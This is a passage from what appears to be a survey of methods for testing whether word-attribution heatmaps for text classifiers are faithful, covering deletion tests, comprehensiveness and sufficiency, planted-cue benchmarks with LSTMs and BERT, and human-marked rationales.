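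The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the newsgroup SVM's scores. It also doesn't apply directly to deleting words from a CNN's input, because a word is either present or absent. If a text has one word and the baseline is the empty text, a complete method gives the word a score equal to how much the output would fall if the word were deleted. Similar mistakes are possible in longer texts. For example, "shuttle" had a Shapley value of 1 although deleting it changed nothing, but this results from averaging over the orders in which words are added, not from the theorem. The theorem applies more naturally to small changes in a word's embedding, but most such changes don't correspond to any text.

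The theorem limits what a person can infer from methods that meet its requirements, but some later papers describe it too broadly. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey cite it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Replies from defenders

Model B is a worst case, and training might rarely produce anything like it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then checked how well the scores showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on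 the tables, though not on the images. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but none of the datasets contained text, and the tests concerned small changes to a feature rather than its removal.

Sarpong and Commey's view that scores depend on each method's assumptions is also a broader defence of them. They add that attribution differs from studying causes, and that most methods support causal conclusions only under conditions that researchers rarely state or meet. Caraker and colleagues likewise stress that their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes Shapley values for each model. On this view, the suppressor's score and the SVM's score of 2.1 for "the" are both correct answers to a narrow question.

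This defence is convincing to researchers who know the formula. It is less convincing to someone who sees only the colours, because a heatmap doesn't show the assumptions behind it, and red on "the" seems to mean that the word is a sign of medicine. The defence also gives up much of attribution's original appeal, that people could use it to predict what a model would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. This can take many runs. For a smooth model with ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. Some questions about words need far fewer. One can find out whether a post would still go to sci.space without its twenty uses of "the" by running the classifier twice, once with them and once without.

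## Deleting the highlighted words

In a deletion test, researchers remove the words that a method has highlighted, run the classifier on the remaining text and measure how much its output changes. If the output stays the same, the classifier didn't need those words. If it changes more than it does when other words are removed, the classifier depended on the highlighted words, even if they look irrelevant. The test measures faithfulness rather than plausibility, because nobody has to judge whether a word like "the" is sensible evidence.

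The documentation of ELI5, a programming library for explaining classifiers, describes a check that an explanation of a newsgroup post was more than a "nice-looking lie". The developers deleted the highlighted words "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech". The classifier, choosing among four newsgroups, then gave a Christian discussion group a probability of 41.4 percent and the medical group sci.med only 37.6 percent.

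This is weaker evidence than it looks. The probabilities might have shifted a lot whichever words the developers had deleted, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of deleting random words. Their command also deletes the letters wherever they occur, so deleting "pain" would turn "painful" into "ful". The library's explanation tool is a version of LIME, which gets its scores by deleting words. This gives it an advantage in a deletion test, because the test largely repeats the measurement behind the scores.

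### Fifty words from each newsgroup post

Arras and colleagues compared deleting highlighted words with deleting random ones in three experiments on their CNNs. They used the 4,963 test posts that still had at least 100 words after preprocessing, and deleted up to 50 words from each by replacing the words' embeddings with zeros. They chose the order of deletion by LRP, by squared gradients or at random, and averaged the results of ten random runs. They scored the words only once, before deleting any. As they deleted words, they tracked the share of posts that the CNN classified correctly.

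| Posts at the start | Category that the scores explain | Deleted first | Result with LRP | Result with squared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | True newsgroup | Highest scores | Accuracy fell most | Fell less than with LRP |
| Misclassified | True newsgroup | Lowest scores | Accuracy rose most | Rose less than with random deletion |
| Misclassified | Newsgroup that the CNN wrongly chose | Highest scores | Accuracy rose most | Rose less than with LRP |

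For the misclassified posts, accuracy starts at zero and rises if the deletions correct the CNN's mistakes. Suppose the CNN puts a sci.space post in sci.med because of the word "sickness". The word probably has a negative score for sci.space and a positive one for sci.med, so both experiments delete it early, and the CNN may then classify the post correctly.

Squared gradients could not do well in the experiment that deletes the lowest-scoring words first, because they are never negative. Their lowest scores are mostly zeros and belong to words that hardly affect the output, so deleting those words had less effect than deleting random ones. The other two experiments are a fairer comparison, and LRP did better in those as well.

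The CNNs with two-word and three-word filters lost accuracy faster than the one with one-word filters when the most relevant words were deleted first. Arras and colleagues suggest that a deletion also makes the surrounding words harder for these networks to interpret, and they see the faster loss as weak evidence that the filters had learned phrases. If so, part of the loss came from the effect on neighbouring words. The experiments also can't measure the influence of some function words. "Of" has no entry in Google's table of embeddings, so the network already receives a blank in its place and deleting it changes little or nothing. Arras and colleagues repeated the random deletions using only words from the table and got almost the same result.

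They didn't run the experiments on the SVM. They wanted to compare LRP with squared gradients, and they argue that the results for the two classifiers would not be comparable, because removing a word from a bag of words has a different effect from blanking a position in a CNN's input. If a post contains "the" twenty times, deleting "the" from the bag of words removes all twenty occurrences, and if the software then rescales the post, the values of the other words rise. Blanking one "the" in the CNN's input leaves the other nineteen, and any filter that had its strongest match at that position uses its next-best match instead.

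This is a good reason not to draw the two classifiers' results on one chart, but one could still test the SVM by itself. One could delete "the", "is" and "of" from every test post, delete other words for comparison, and count how often the predicted newsgroup changes. The SVM's weights show that a function word added to a score. The count would show whether that ever decided a classification, which neither the weights nor the heatmap can show.

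### The smallest set that changes the class

Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014) turned the deletion test into a way to produce explanations. It defines an explanation as a set of words in a document such that removing all of them changes the predicted class, but removing only some of them does not.

For example, suppose a linear classifier gives a web page a score of 0.95 for adult content, and any score above zero counts as adult. "Adult" contributes 0.6 to the score, "enter" 0.5, "welcome" 0.3 and "and" 0.1, while the constant and the remaining words lower it. Removing "adult" and "enter" takes the score to −0.15, so these two words are an explanation. Removing "adult", "welcome" and "and" takes it to −0.05, so these three words are also an explanation. "And" is needed because removing only "adult" and "welcome" would leave the score at 0.05,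 and the page would still count as adult.

Trying every combination of words is impossible for all but very short texts, so Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, searches selectively:

1. It removes each word by itself and records the new score. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation.
2. Among the words that didn't change the class, it takes the one whose removal lowered the score most, and tries removing it together with each other word in turn.
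3. It keeps extending whichever incomplete set has lowered the score most so far, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found.
4. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, 30 by default.

For a linear classifier with two classes, Martens and Provost prove that no explanation is smaller than the first one SEDC finds. The search removes the words with the largest contributions until the score passes the threshold. If that takes *k* words, removing the *k* − 1 words with the largest contributions was not enough, so removing any other *k* − 1 words would not be enough either. The proof requires the remaining words to keep their values when another is removed. This condition fails if the software rescales the shortened document. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers or tasks with more than two classes, where smaller explanations may exist.

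They tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages from a firm that helps advertisers keep their advertisements away from unsuitable content. Half of the pages contained adult material. These are the results when an explanation could have up to 30 words:

| | Linear SVM | Nonlinear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Pages for which SEDC found an explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
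| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

An extra search for smaller explanations shortened them by a word in fewer than 1 percent of cases and took up to two hours per explanation. An explanation of fifteen words is small compared with a vocabulary of 73,730, but the words vary a great deal from page to page. The 2,000 words with the largest weights were not enough to explain even half of the pages, so a developer can learn little from a model's top words about why it blocked a particular page.

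These sets can include function words. For one page with a score of 0.895, removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" was enough to change the class. Removing a different set, "searches", "men", "lesbian", "domain", "and" and "adult", left the score at −0.0002. A third set had "appraisal" in place of "and", and removing it left the score at −0.0023. Since the model is linear, "and" contributed only about 0.002 less than "appraisal". The SVM therefore used "and" as evidence of adult content, and a highlight on it would be faithful whether or not the word is good evidence.

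Martens and Provost found a reason for "welcome", another word that looks irrelevant. Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Other explanations pointed to mistakes in the model or the labels. The SVM classified one harmless page as adult because of "searches" and "airline". Another page had the human label "non-adult", but the 35 words in its explanation included "porn" and "explicit" as well as "you", "these" and "if", so the label was probably wrong.

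Martens and Provost say that their explanations are always correct in a technical sense, since removing the words changes the class by definition. They leave open whether a counterintuitive explanation is due to the search method or only to the classifier. Both can contribute, because the classifier determines which sets of words change the class and the search determines which of those sets a user sees. A user who saw only the four-word explanation above would not learn that "and" also counted.

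### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To grade heatmaps from any method, researchers often use two measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for which people had marked the evidence in each text. Let *s* be the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the full text, and let *R* be the highlighted words. Shanklin and colleagues give the definitions as

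comprehensiveness = *s*(full text) − *s*(text without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(full text) − *s*(*R* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability of 0.90 for sci.space, 0.30 without the highlighted words, and 0.85 with only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful heatmap should have high comprehensiveness, because the probability falls sharply without the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, despite the name, because the probability falls little when only those words remain.

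A heatmap can score well on both measures by highlighting too many words. If it marks every word, *R* is the full text, so sufficiency is a perfect 0, and comprehensiveness compares the full text with an empty one. A fair comparison therefore needs heatmaps that mark the same number of words.

Deleting words one after another is still misleading when words are redundant. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either "orbit" or "NASA" is enough for the classifier, whichever is deleted first looks useless because the other remains.

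The usual remedy is to delete words together. Comprehensiveness does this if both words are highlighted, and SEDC can report the pair as an explanation. But SEDC can miss the pair in a long post where removing any of dozens of other words lowers the score slightly. Removing "orbit" or "NASA" alone doesn't lower the score, so the search follows the other words first and may use up its 30 rounds before it tries removing the pair.

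### Three measures and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues' proof that such measures can disagree also covers a third one, infidelity, which treats each word's score as a prediction of how the output will change. In their example, which deletes one word at a time, it is the average of

(score of the word − fall in output when that word is deleted)²

over all the words, so lower is better.

Their example is a text of four features, which could be the words "orbit", "shuttle", "launch" and "crew". The full text has a class score of 20, which falls to 8 without "orbit", 17 without "shuttle", 18 without "launch" and 19 without "crew". The relevant scores with only two words left are 1 ("orbit" and "shuttle"), 7 ("shuttle" and "launch"), 6 ("launch" and "crew") and 5 ("orbit" and "crew"). Dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

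Three heatmaps give the four words different scores, and each marks its top two:

| Scores for "orbit", "shuttle", "launch", "crew" | Marked words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | "orbit", "shuttle" | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | "shuttle", "launch" | 25.5 | **20 − 7 = 13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
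| 2, 1, 4, 3 | "launch", "crew" | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | **20 − 1 = 19** |

Each measure ranks a different heatmap first. The heatmap with perfect infidelity assigns each word the exact drop in score from leaving out that word alone, but it ranks last on the other two measures. Adding "orbit" to the other three words raises the score by 12, but "orbit" and "shuttle" without the others score only 1. The classifier isn't obviously strange, since adding a word never lowers its score.

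Shanklin and colleagues see the three measures as tests of different claims, not as more or less accurate measurements of one quantity. A highlight might mean that the output depends on the marked words, that those words are enough to produce it, or that each word's score predicts the effect of changing that word. Readers can't tell which from the colours, so the right measure depends on how the highlights will be used.

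They illustrate this with American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use alone would lower the score by 4. If the lender had recorded one of them wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Changing one factor at a time isn't a general solution either, because it misses redundant factors, as with "orbit" and "NASA".

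When "the" is highlighted, the usual doubt is whether the output depended on it. Comprehensiveness tests this by deleting the word. Sufficiency would be a poor choice because it would run the classifier on "the" alone, and a bad result there wouldn't mean that the word had no influence in the complete post.

### Texts with gaps

All these measures run the classifier on texts that nobody would write. A post with fifty blanks is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. The problem is milder for a bag-of-words model, where a shortened post is just another list of word counts, although a long post without a single "the" would still be unusual.

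Random deletions also leave gaps, so gaps in general can't explain why accuracy fell further when Arras and colleagues used LRP scores to choose the words. But the comparison isn't perfect, because LRP's top words for the CNN were mostly content words, whereas a random selection from ordinary English includes many function words. Losing fifty nouns and verbs probably damages a text more than losing fifty words of all kinds. Deleting random content words would be a stricter comparison.

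The model's output can also stay high on strange texts when it ought to fall. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2018 with input reduction, which reverses the usual deletion test by repeatedly removing the word that seems least important, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The few remaining words often make no sense to people, but the model remains confident. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model still picked the same answer from the accompanying passage.

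By the sufficiency measure, "did" is an excellent explanation of that answer. It may also be correct, if the model took the answer from the passage and barely used the question. But the model had never learned to handle one-word questions, so its confidence on "did" is poor evidence of how it handled the full sentence. Feng and colleagues trained models to be less certain about such shortened inputs, after which input reduction left more sensible words. This improves the model, but the explanation then describes the new model instead of the original.

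Retraining a classifier after deleting the highlighted words can also make a correct heatmap look wrong. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to delete the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on text with gaps, a fall in accuracy must come from lost information. Zhou and colleagues object that accuracy may not fall even if the scores were right. If a classifier relies only on the word "keith", a heatmap that marks "keith" is correct. But if "caltech" is equally predictive, a new classifier trained without "keith" can use "caltech" and be just as accurate, so the heatmap fails the test. The test measures whether the remaining data can substitute for the deleted words, which doesn't establish which words the original classifier used.

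The gaps can also become evidence. If an attribution method tends to mark the opening words of posts about space and the closing words of posts about medicine, a new position-sensitive model could predict the category from where the blanks are. Its accuracy would stay high even though the useful words were gone.

Another approach is to train the model on text with gaps from the start, so that researchers can later run the deletion test on the same model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Steerling-8B learns to restore text in which a mask has replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them. Most language models instead learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and see no blanks in training. Steerling-8B thus learns to treat a mask as a position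 with no information, and Madsen and colleagues argue that replacing a token with a mask gives the model a familiar kind of input. They report that its average benchmark results are within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Training on randomly masked text makes blanks familiar to the model, but a deletion test still requires choosing which words to mask, and random masking rarely removes all of a text's topical words. Redundant words also remain a problem, perhaps a bigger one. A model trained to restore missing words can infer many of them from context, so masking a word doesn't necessarily remove its information. "The" is among the easiest words to restore, so masking it could leave the output unchanged even if the model had been using it.

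## Tests with planted evidence

Deletion tests run a classifier on texts with words removed, which leaves some doubt about how it treats intact texts. Researchers can avoid this problem by instead arranging the training data so that only certain words reveal the label. They then know which words an accurate classifier uses before they apply any attribution method.

Zhou and colleagues first give every text a new label at random, which breaks the connection between the wording and the label. They then plant a cue that depends on the new label, such as a word that appears in only one class. A classifier that ignores the cue will be right half the time on average, and its chance of getting 97 percent of 1,000 labels right is practically zero. A classifier that does much better than half must therefore be using the cue, so a correct explanation has to highlight it.

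The random labels are essential because otherwise the classifier could use evidence other than what was planted. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained classifiers to recognise the scene. In one version, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did, so they expected the dog to get a higher score than in a version with dogs in every scene. Zhou and colleagues object that the classifier could recognise a bamboo forest by the bamboo, in which case a low score for the dog would be correct. Yang and Kim did find that accuracy fell when they removed the dog, but that check again relies on images unlike those used in training.

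A classifier can also use the absence of a planted cue. If only one class has a watermark, the classifier can recognise the other class by the lack of one. Zhou and colleagues therefore count highlights as correct anywhere in an image that the cue could have appeared. A text heatmap can't show a missing word, because the word has no position to colour. Their text experiments avoid this problem by planting a different word in each class.

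### Articles in beer reviews

The researchers planted articles, so the experiments are especially relevant to highlighted function words. They took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned "positive" and "negative" labels at random, and changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. They trained an LSTM with an attention layer on 10,000 of the reviews. It classified over 97 percent of the test reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles.

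The attention weights hardly show this. In the first run, articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, only slightly more than if it had been spread evenly over each review. In the reviews that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the articles stood out at most from the words next to them.

They also built two datasets in which only half of each review had informative articles. In one, the articles in the first half matched the label, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. In the other, the halves swapped roles. They trained a model 11 times on each of the three datasets, always with over 97 percent accuracy. These are the mean shares of attention, with the standard deviation over the runs and, in brackets, the share of the words:

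| Informative articles | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles | Attention on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4 (7.9%) | – | 89.7% ± 2.4 (92.1%) |
| First half | 15.9% ± 25.7 (4.1%) | 5.9% ± 4.0 (3.8%) | 78.2% ± 24.7 (92.1%) |
| Second half | 12.0% ± 8.4 (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% ± 16.7 (92.1%) |

One model trained on the dataset with informative first halves put nearly all its attention on the informative articles in the plotted review, as expected. The pattern didn't hold across repeated training runs. The standard deviation was 25.7 around a mean of 15.9, which suggests that one or two unusual runs account for much of the average. With informative second halves, both sets of articles received a share of the attention about three times their share of the words. Attention favoured articles in that case, but it didn't distinguish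 the informative ones from the rest.

This is probably because the LSTM's summary at each position includes information about the surrounding words, so the model can attend to "beer" and still detect that "the" came before it. If so, the attention weights correctly show which positions the model used. But a reader takes a highlight on "beer" to mean that the word itself mattered, which isn't possible in this dataset.

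Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier receives only those. They trained one version by reinforcement learning and the other with a smoother approximation to the choice of words. When every article was informative, both versions picked almost exactly the right words, except that the second version, when limited to about 7 percent of the words, tended to pick the first few words of each review. Those still included some articles, and a single article is enough to determine the label.

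When half of the articles were uninformative, both versions still picked almost only articles, but not always the informative ones. The reinforcement-learning version in particular left out some informative articles and included uninformative ones. Both versions did better than attention. The classifier can't have used any word that the selector left out, but it could ignore a word that the selector included, so a highlighted "the" might have had no effect.

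Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on images, using photographs of birds with planted watermarks, blur and other alterations. None of the five methods they tried consistently gave nearly all the credit to the altered region. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69 percent of the credit to altered regions that covered 40 percent of the image. These numbers don't transfer directly to text, partly because LIME scores patches of pixels in an image but separate words in a text.

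### Shortcuts in LSTM and BERT classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested LIME and several gradient methods on text. They kept the real texts and labels and added artificial examples, making each dataset 20 percent larger. To make each one, they copied a real text, inserted invented tokens at random places and set the label by a rule about those tokens. The classifier therefore learned the planted rule along with its ordinary task, much as a real classifier might learn a spurious cue alongside good evidence.

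They used three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the last two rules, they also put single tokens into some of the real texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier couldn't treat a lone token as evidence. To check that the classifiers had learned the rules, they tested them on texts that all contained a planted rule. Every classifier was at least 99.7 percent accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed.

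The texts were sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. For each method, Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the planted tokens were at the top of its ranking, looking at one word for the single-token rule and two for the others. The table averages their results over the three datasets, in percent:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
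|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 78 | 86 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of unknown-word or mask tokens | 100 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

The length of the gradient is the square root of the squared gradient, so it ranks words in the same order. This measure was nearly perfect for BERT, even though it has no sign, but it was the worst of the five on every rule for the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single token in the LSTM but fewer than half in BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each of its layers has a connection that lets information bypass it, but they didn't test this explanation.

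The context rule comes closest to how many function words work, such as "no" in Riloff's "no casualties". For BERT, LIME's precision fell from 99 percent for single tokens to 75 percent for tokens in context. The LSTM's gradients got about 50 percent on the context rule, as they would if they found only one of the two tokens in each text. On the toxic comments, a reader would have had to check the LSTM's top 26 words on average to find both tokens. A method can therefore reliably find a word like "orbit" and still miss a word like "no".

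Small choices in the calculation also mattered. For BERT, averaging the numbers in a word's gradient instead of measuring the gradient's length cut precision to between 34 and 46 percent, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel. LIME found 67 percent of the single tokens in toxic comments for BERT with 100 altered copies of each text, and 98 percent with 1,000. Using 3,000 copies added little. Claims that integrated gradients or LIME works on text should therefore include the settings used.

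All of these results come from one training run per model. Zhou and colleagues' attention weights varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The large contrast between BERT and the LSTM is harder to dismiss, because it appears with all three rules.

### Documents spliced from several classes

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, planted whole sentences instead of words. They trained classifiers on ordinary newsgroup posts and restaurant and business reviews, then shuffled the sentences of the test texts and joined them in groups of ten. If a classifier assigns such a mixture to the sci.space newsgroup, the most important word for that decision should usually be in a sentence from a sci.space post. An attribution method gets a point if the word it scores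 highest is in a sentence from the predicted class.

One of their classifiers was a CNN with max-pooling and pre-trained embeddings, like the one Arras and colleagues used, though its filters were five words wide. Here are the percentages of points that some of the methods got for this CNN and for an LSTM on newsgroup mixtures:

| Method | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 89 | 79 |
| Gradient times input | 89 | 59 |
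| Length of the gradient | 79 | 25 |
| Leaving out one word | 82 | 54 |
| LIMSSE | 89 | 83 |
| Random word | 21 | 22 |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME, runs the classifier on thousands of passages of one to six words. LRP's score for the CNN is good evidence that the method's heatmaps of CNNs are not arbitrary. For the LSTM, the length of the gradient did barely better than random selection. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the length having no sign, which is a serious handicap in a text full of evidence for other classes. The handicap mattered less in Bastings and colleagues' tests because those texts contained a cue that determined the label.

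The test is loose, though. A highlight on "the" earns a point if the word is in the right sentence, so the test can't detect when a method highlights the wrong word in that sentence. A method could also score well without examining the classifier, by highlighting the word most strongly associated with the predicted newsgroup in the training posts. And some sentences in a favourable review are neutral or critical. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's origin is an imperfect guide to its relevance, and consider the scores more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measurements.

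Their second test used grammar. Networks read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, which normally depends on the subject. LRP gave the subject the highest score in 86 to 91 percent of correct predictions, depending on the network. LIMSSE did so in only 62 to 67 percent, because its short passages can separate a subject from a distant verb. Always picking the word just before the verb would do about as well. Here too, the answer key had a flaw involving a function word. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a sensible clue that the verb is plural, but a method that highlights it gets no point because "few" isn't a noun.

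Poerner and colleagues prefer such tests to human judgement because an annotator may not mark the words a classifier uses. For example, the name "Kolstad" appears 13 times in 20 Newsgroups, 11 of them in sci.electronics. LRP marked it as evidence for that group in one post, but the human annotator did not. A classifier probably does learn this association, so scoring LRP against the annotator's marks would penalise it for a correct highlight.

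### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. Suppose a perfect method highlights every "the" in a positive beer review. A person who doesn't know about the planted articles would probably conclude that the model or the method is broken. The highlights don't show that negative reviews never contain "the", so to work out the rule, the person would need to compare heatmaps from both classes and notice that one class has only "the" and the other only "a".

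Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background was paired with one class. They then added the cue to images that a classifier had put in other classes, and counted the classifier as relying on the cue if it changed its prediction for more than 85 percent of them. For comparison, they used classifiers that changed their predictions for less than 10 percent as normal models.

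Gradient-based heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the classifier didn't, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the classifier used it. For the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using an index on which 1 means identical. The four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

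They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. For the classifier with a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with gradient heatmaps, whether or not people had received the warning. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only for people who had received the warning and saw another type of explanation, which scores concepts that the user specifies in advance.

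*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But a person may not notice a measurable difference between the explanations of a normal model and those of one that relies on spurious cues, especially since an auditor usually has only the suspect model.

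Both studies assume that nobody is trying to hide the cue, but a dishonest developer can make explanations highlight stop words without changing a model's predictions.

### Interventions inside a language model

Researchers can also test attribution scores by changing the input, for instance by masking a word, or by changing a variable inside the model, and then checking whether the scores predicted the effect. Madsen and colleagues define scores as faithful for a specified set of interventions if they predict the effects within a stated tolerance and if the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs.

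*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines a test for large language models in which each word's score sets the probability that the word stays in the text. A method that gives every word a high score can look more faithful only because it keeps more of the text. The paper proposes adjusting the scores so that all methods keep the same expected amount. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but unlike a planted cue, it doesn't provide a known right answer.

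*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests SHAP on features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal numbers into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features and used SHAP to score each feature. They then altered features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

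Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was weak (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network). The scores did not reliably predict whether changing a feature would make "wonderful" more or less likely. For the neural network, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, so agreement between methods did not show that they had found the features that affected GPT-2's output.

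SHAP explained the added classifiers, and its scores for the linear one were exact. These results don't show that SHAP miscalculated, because GPT-2 may use the features differently from a classifier trained on them. They are better evidence against treating an explanation of the added classifier as an explanation of the language model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that had a known effect on sentiment. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in images, where methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

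### From planted cues to natural ones

A test with a planted cue has a clear answer because the cue alone determines the label, which natural cues rarely do. For example, "henry" was only a partial clue to sci.space, and posts containing it also had topical words that the SVM could use, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between "henry" and those words.

Zhou and colleagues' image experiments show how quickly the right answer becomes uncertain. Suppose that they keep 80 percent of the original labels and flip the rest, and that the planted cue matches the new labels perfectly. A model that had only the original image could then be right up to 80 percent of the time, and one that had only the cue could always be right. Guessing gives 50 percent. If the image alone does reach 80 percent, the Shapley values for accuracy are

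cue: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

image: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

so the cue deserves 70 percent of the credit. If the model makes less use of the image, the cue deserves more. Any share from 70 to 100 percent could be correct, even under this one definition of credit, whereas random labels would leave only 100 percent.

Failure in a planted test is more informative than success. If attention can't identify articles when nothing else predicts the label, we have little reason to trust it with a weaker cue in the same kind of network. Success with "#0" is weaker evidence that a method will find real cues, which can be common words, overlap with other evidence or depend on context. The results also depend on the model, since they differed between BERT and the LSTM.

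Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before each audit. The developer plants a cue in the data, trains a model that has to use it and checks whether the method finds it. This works best if the planted cue resembles the one the developer is worried about. For the newsgroup CNN, one could assign the labels at random, leave "the" in only one class and check whether LRP highlights it. If it did, the pale "the" in the original heatmap would be better evidence that the CNN made little use of the word. If it didn't, we could conclude nothing from the lack of colour.

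## Comparison with evidence marked by people

Real datasets have no planted cue, so nobody knows in advance which words a classifier uses. Many researchers therefore use people's judgement as the standard. They ask annotators to mark the words or passages that support a document's label, known as a human rationale, and measure how well a method's highlights match it.

### How annotators mark evidence

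*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets with human rationales into a common format. The tasks include judging film reviews as positive or negative (Movie Reviews), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), answering questions about a passage (BoolQ and MultiRC) and finding the results of medical trials (Evidence Inference). The average text length in a dataset ranges from about 16 words to nearly 4,800.

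The evidence people mark depends a lot on their instructions. The original annotators of the film reviews didn't have to mark everything relevant. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in reviews. In the validation data, these exhaustive marks cover 19.1 percent of the words, compared with 7.5 percent for the original marks. A method scored against the original marks could lose points for highlighting good evidence that an annotator didn't have to mark.

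Some instructions also depend on the label. In e-SNLI, annotators saw two sentences and a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For "neither", they could mark words only in the second.

Most rationales in ERASER are whole sentences, so "the" counts as evidence whenever it is in a marked sentence. In datasets with word-level marks, few annotators would mark "the" by itself. Highlighting "the" could therefore be right in one dataset and wrong in another, depending on whether annotators had to mark sentences or words.

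### Scoring the overlap

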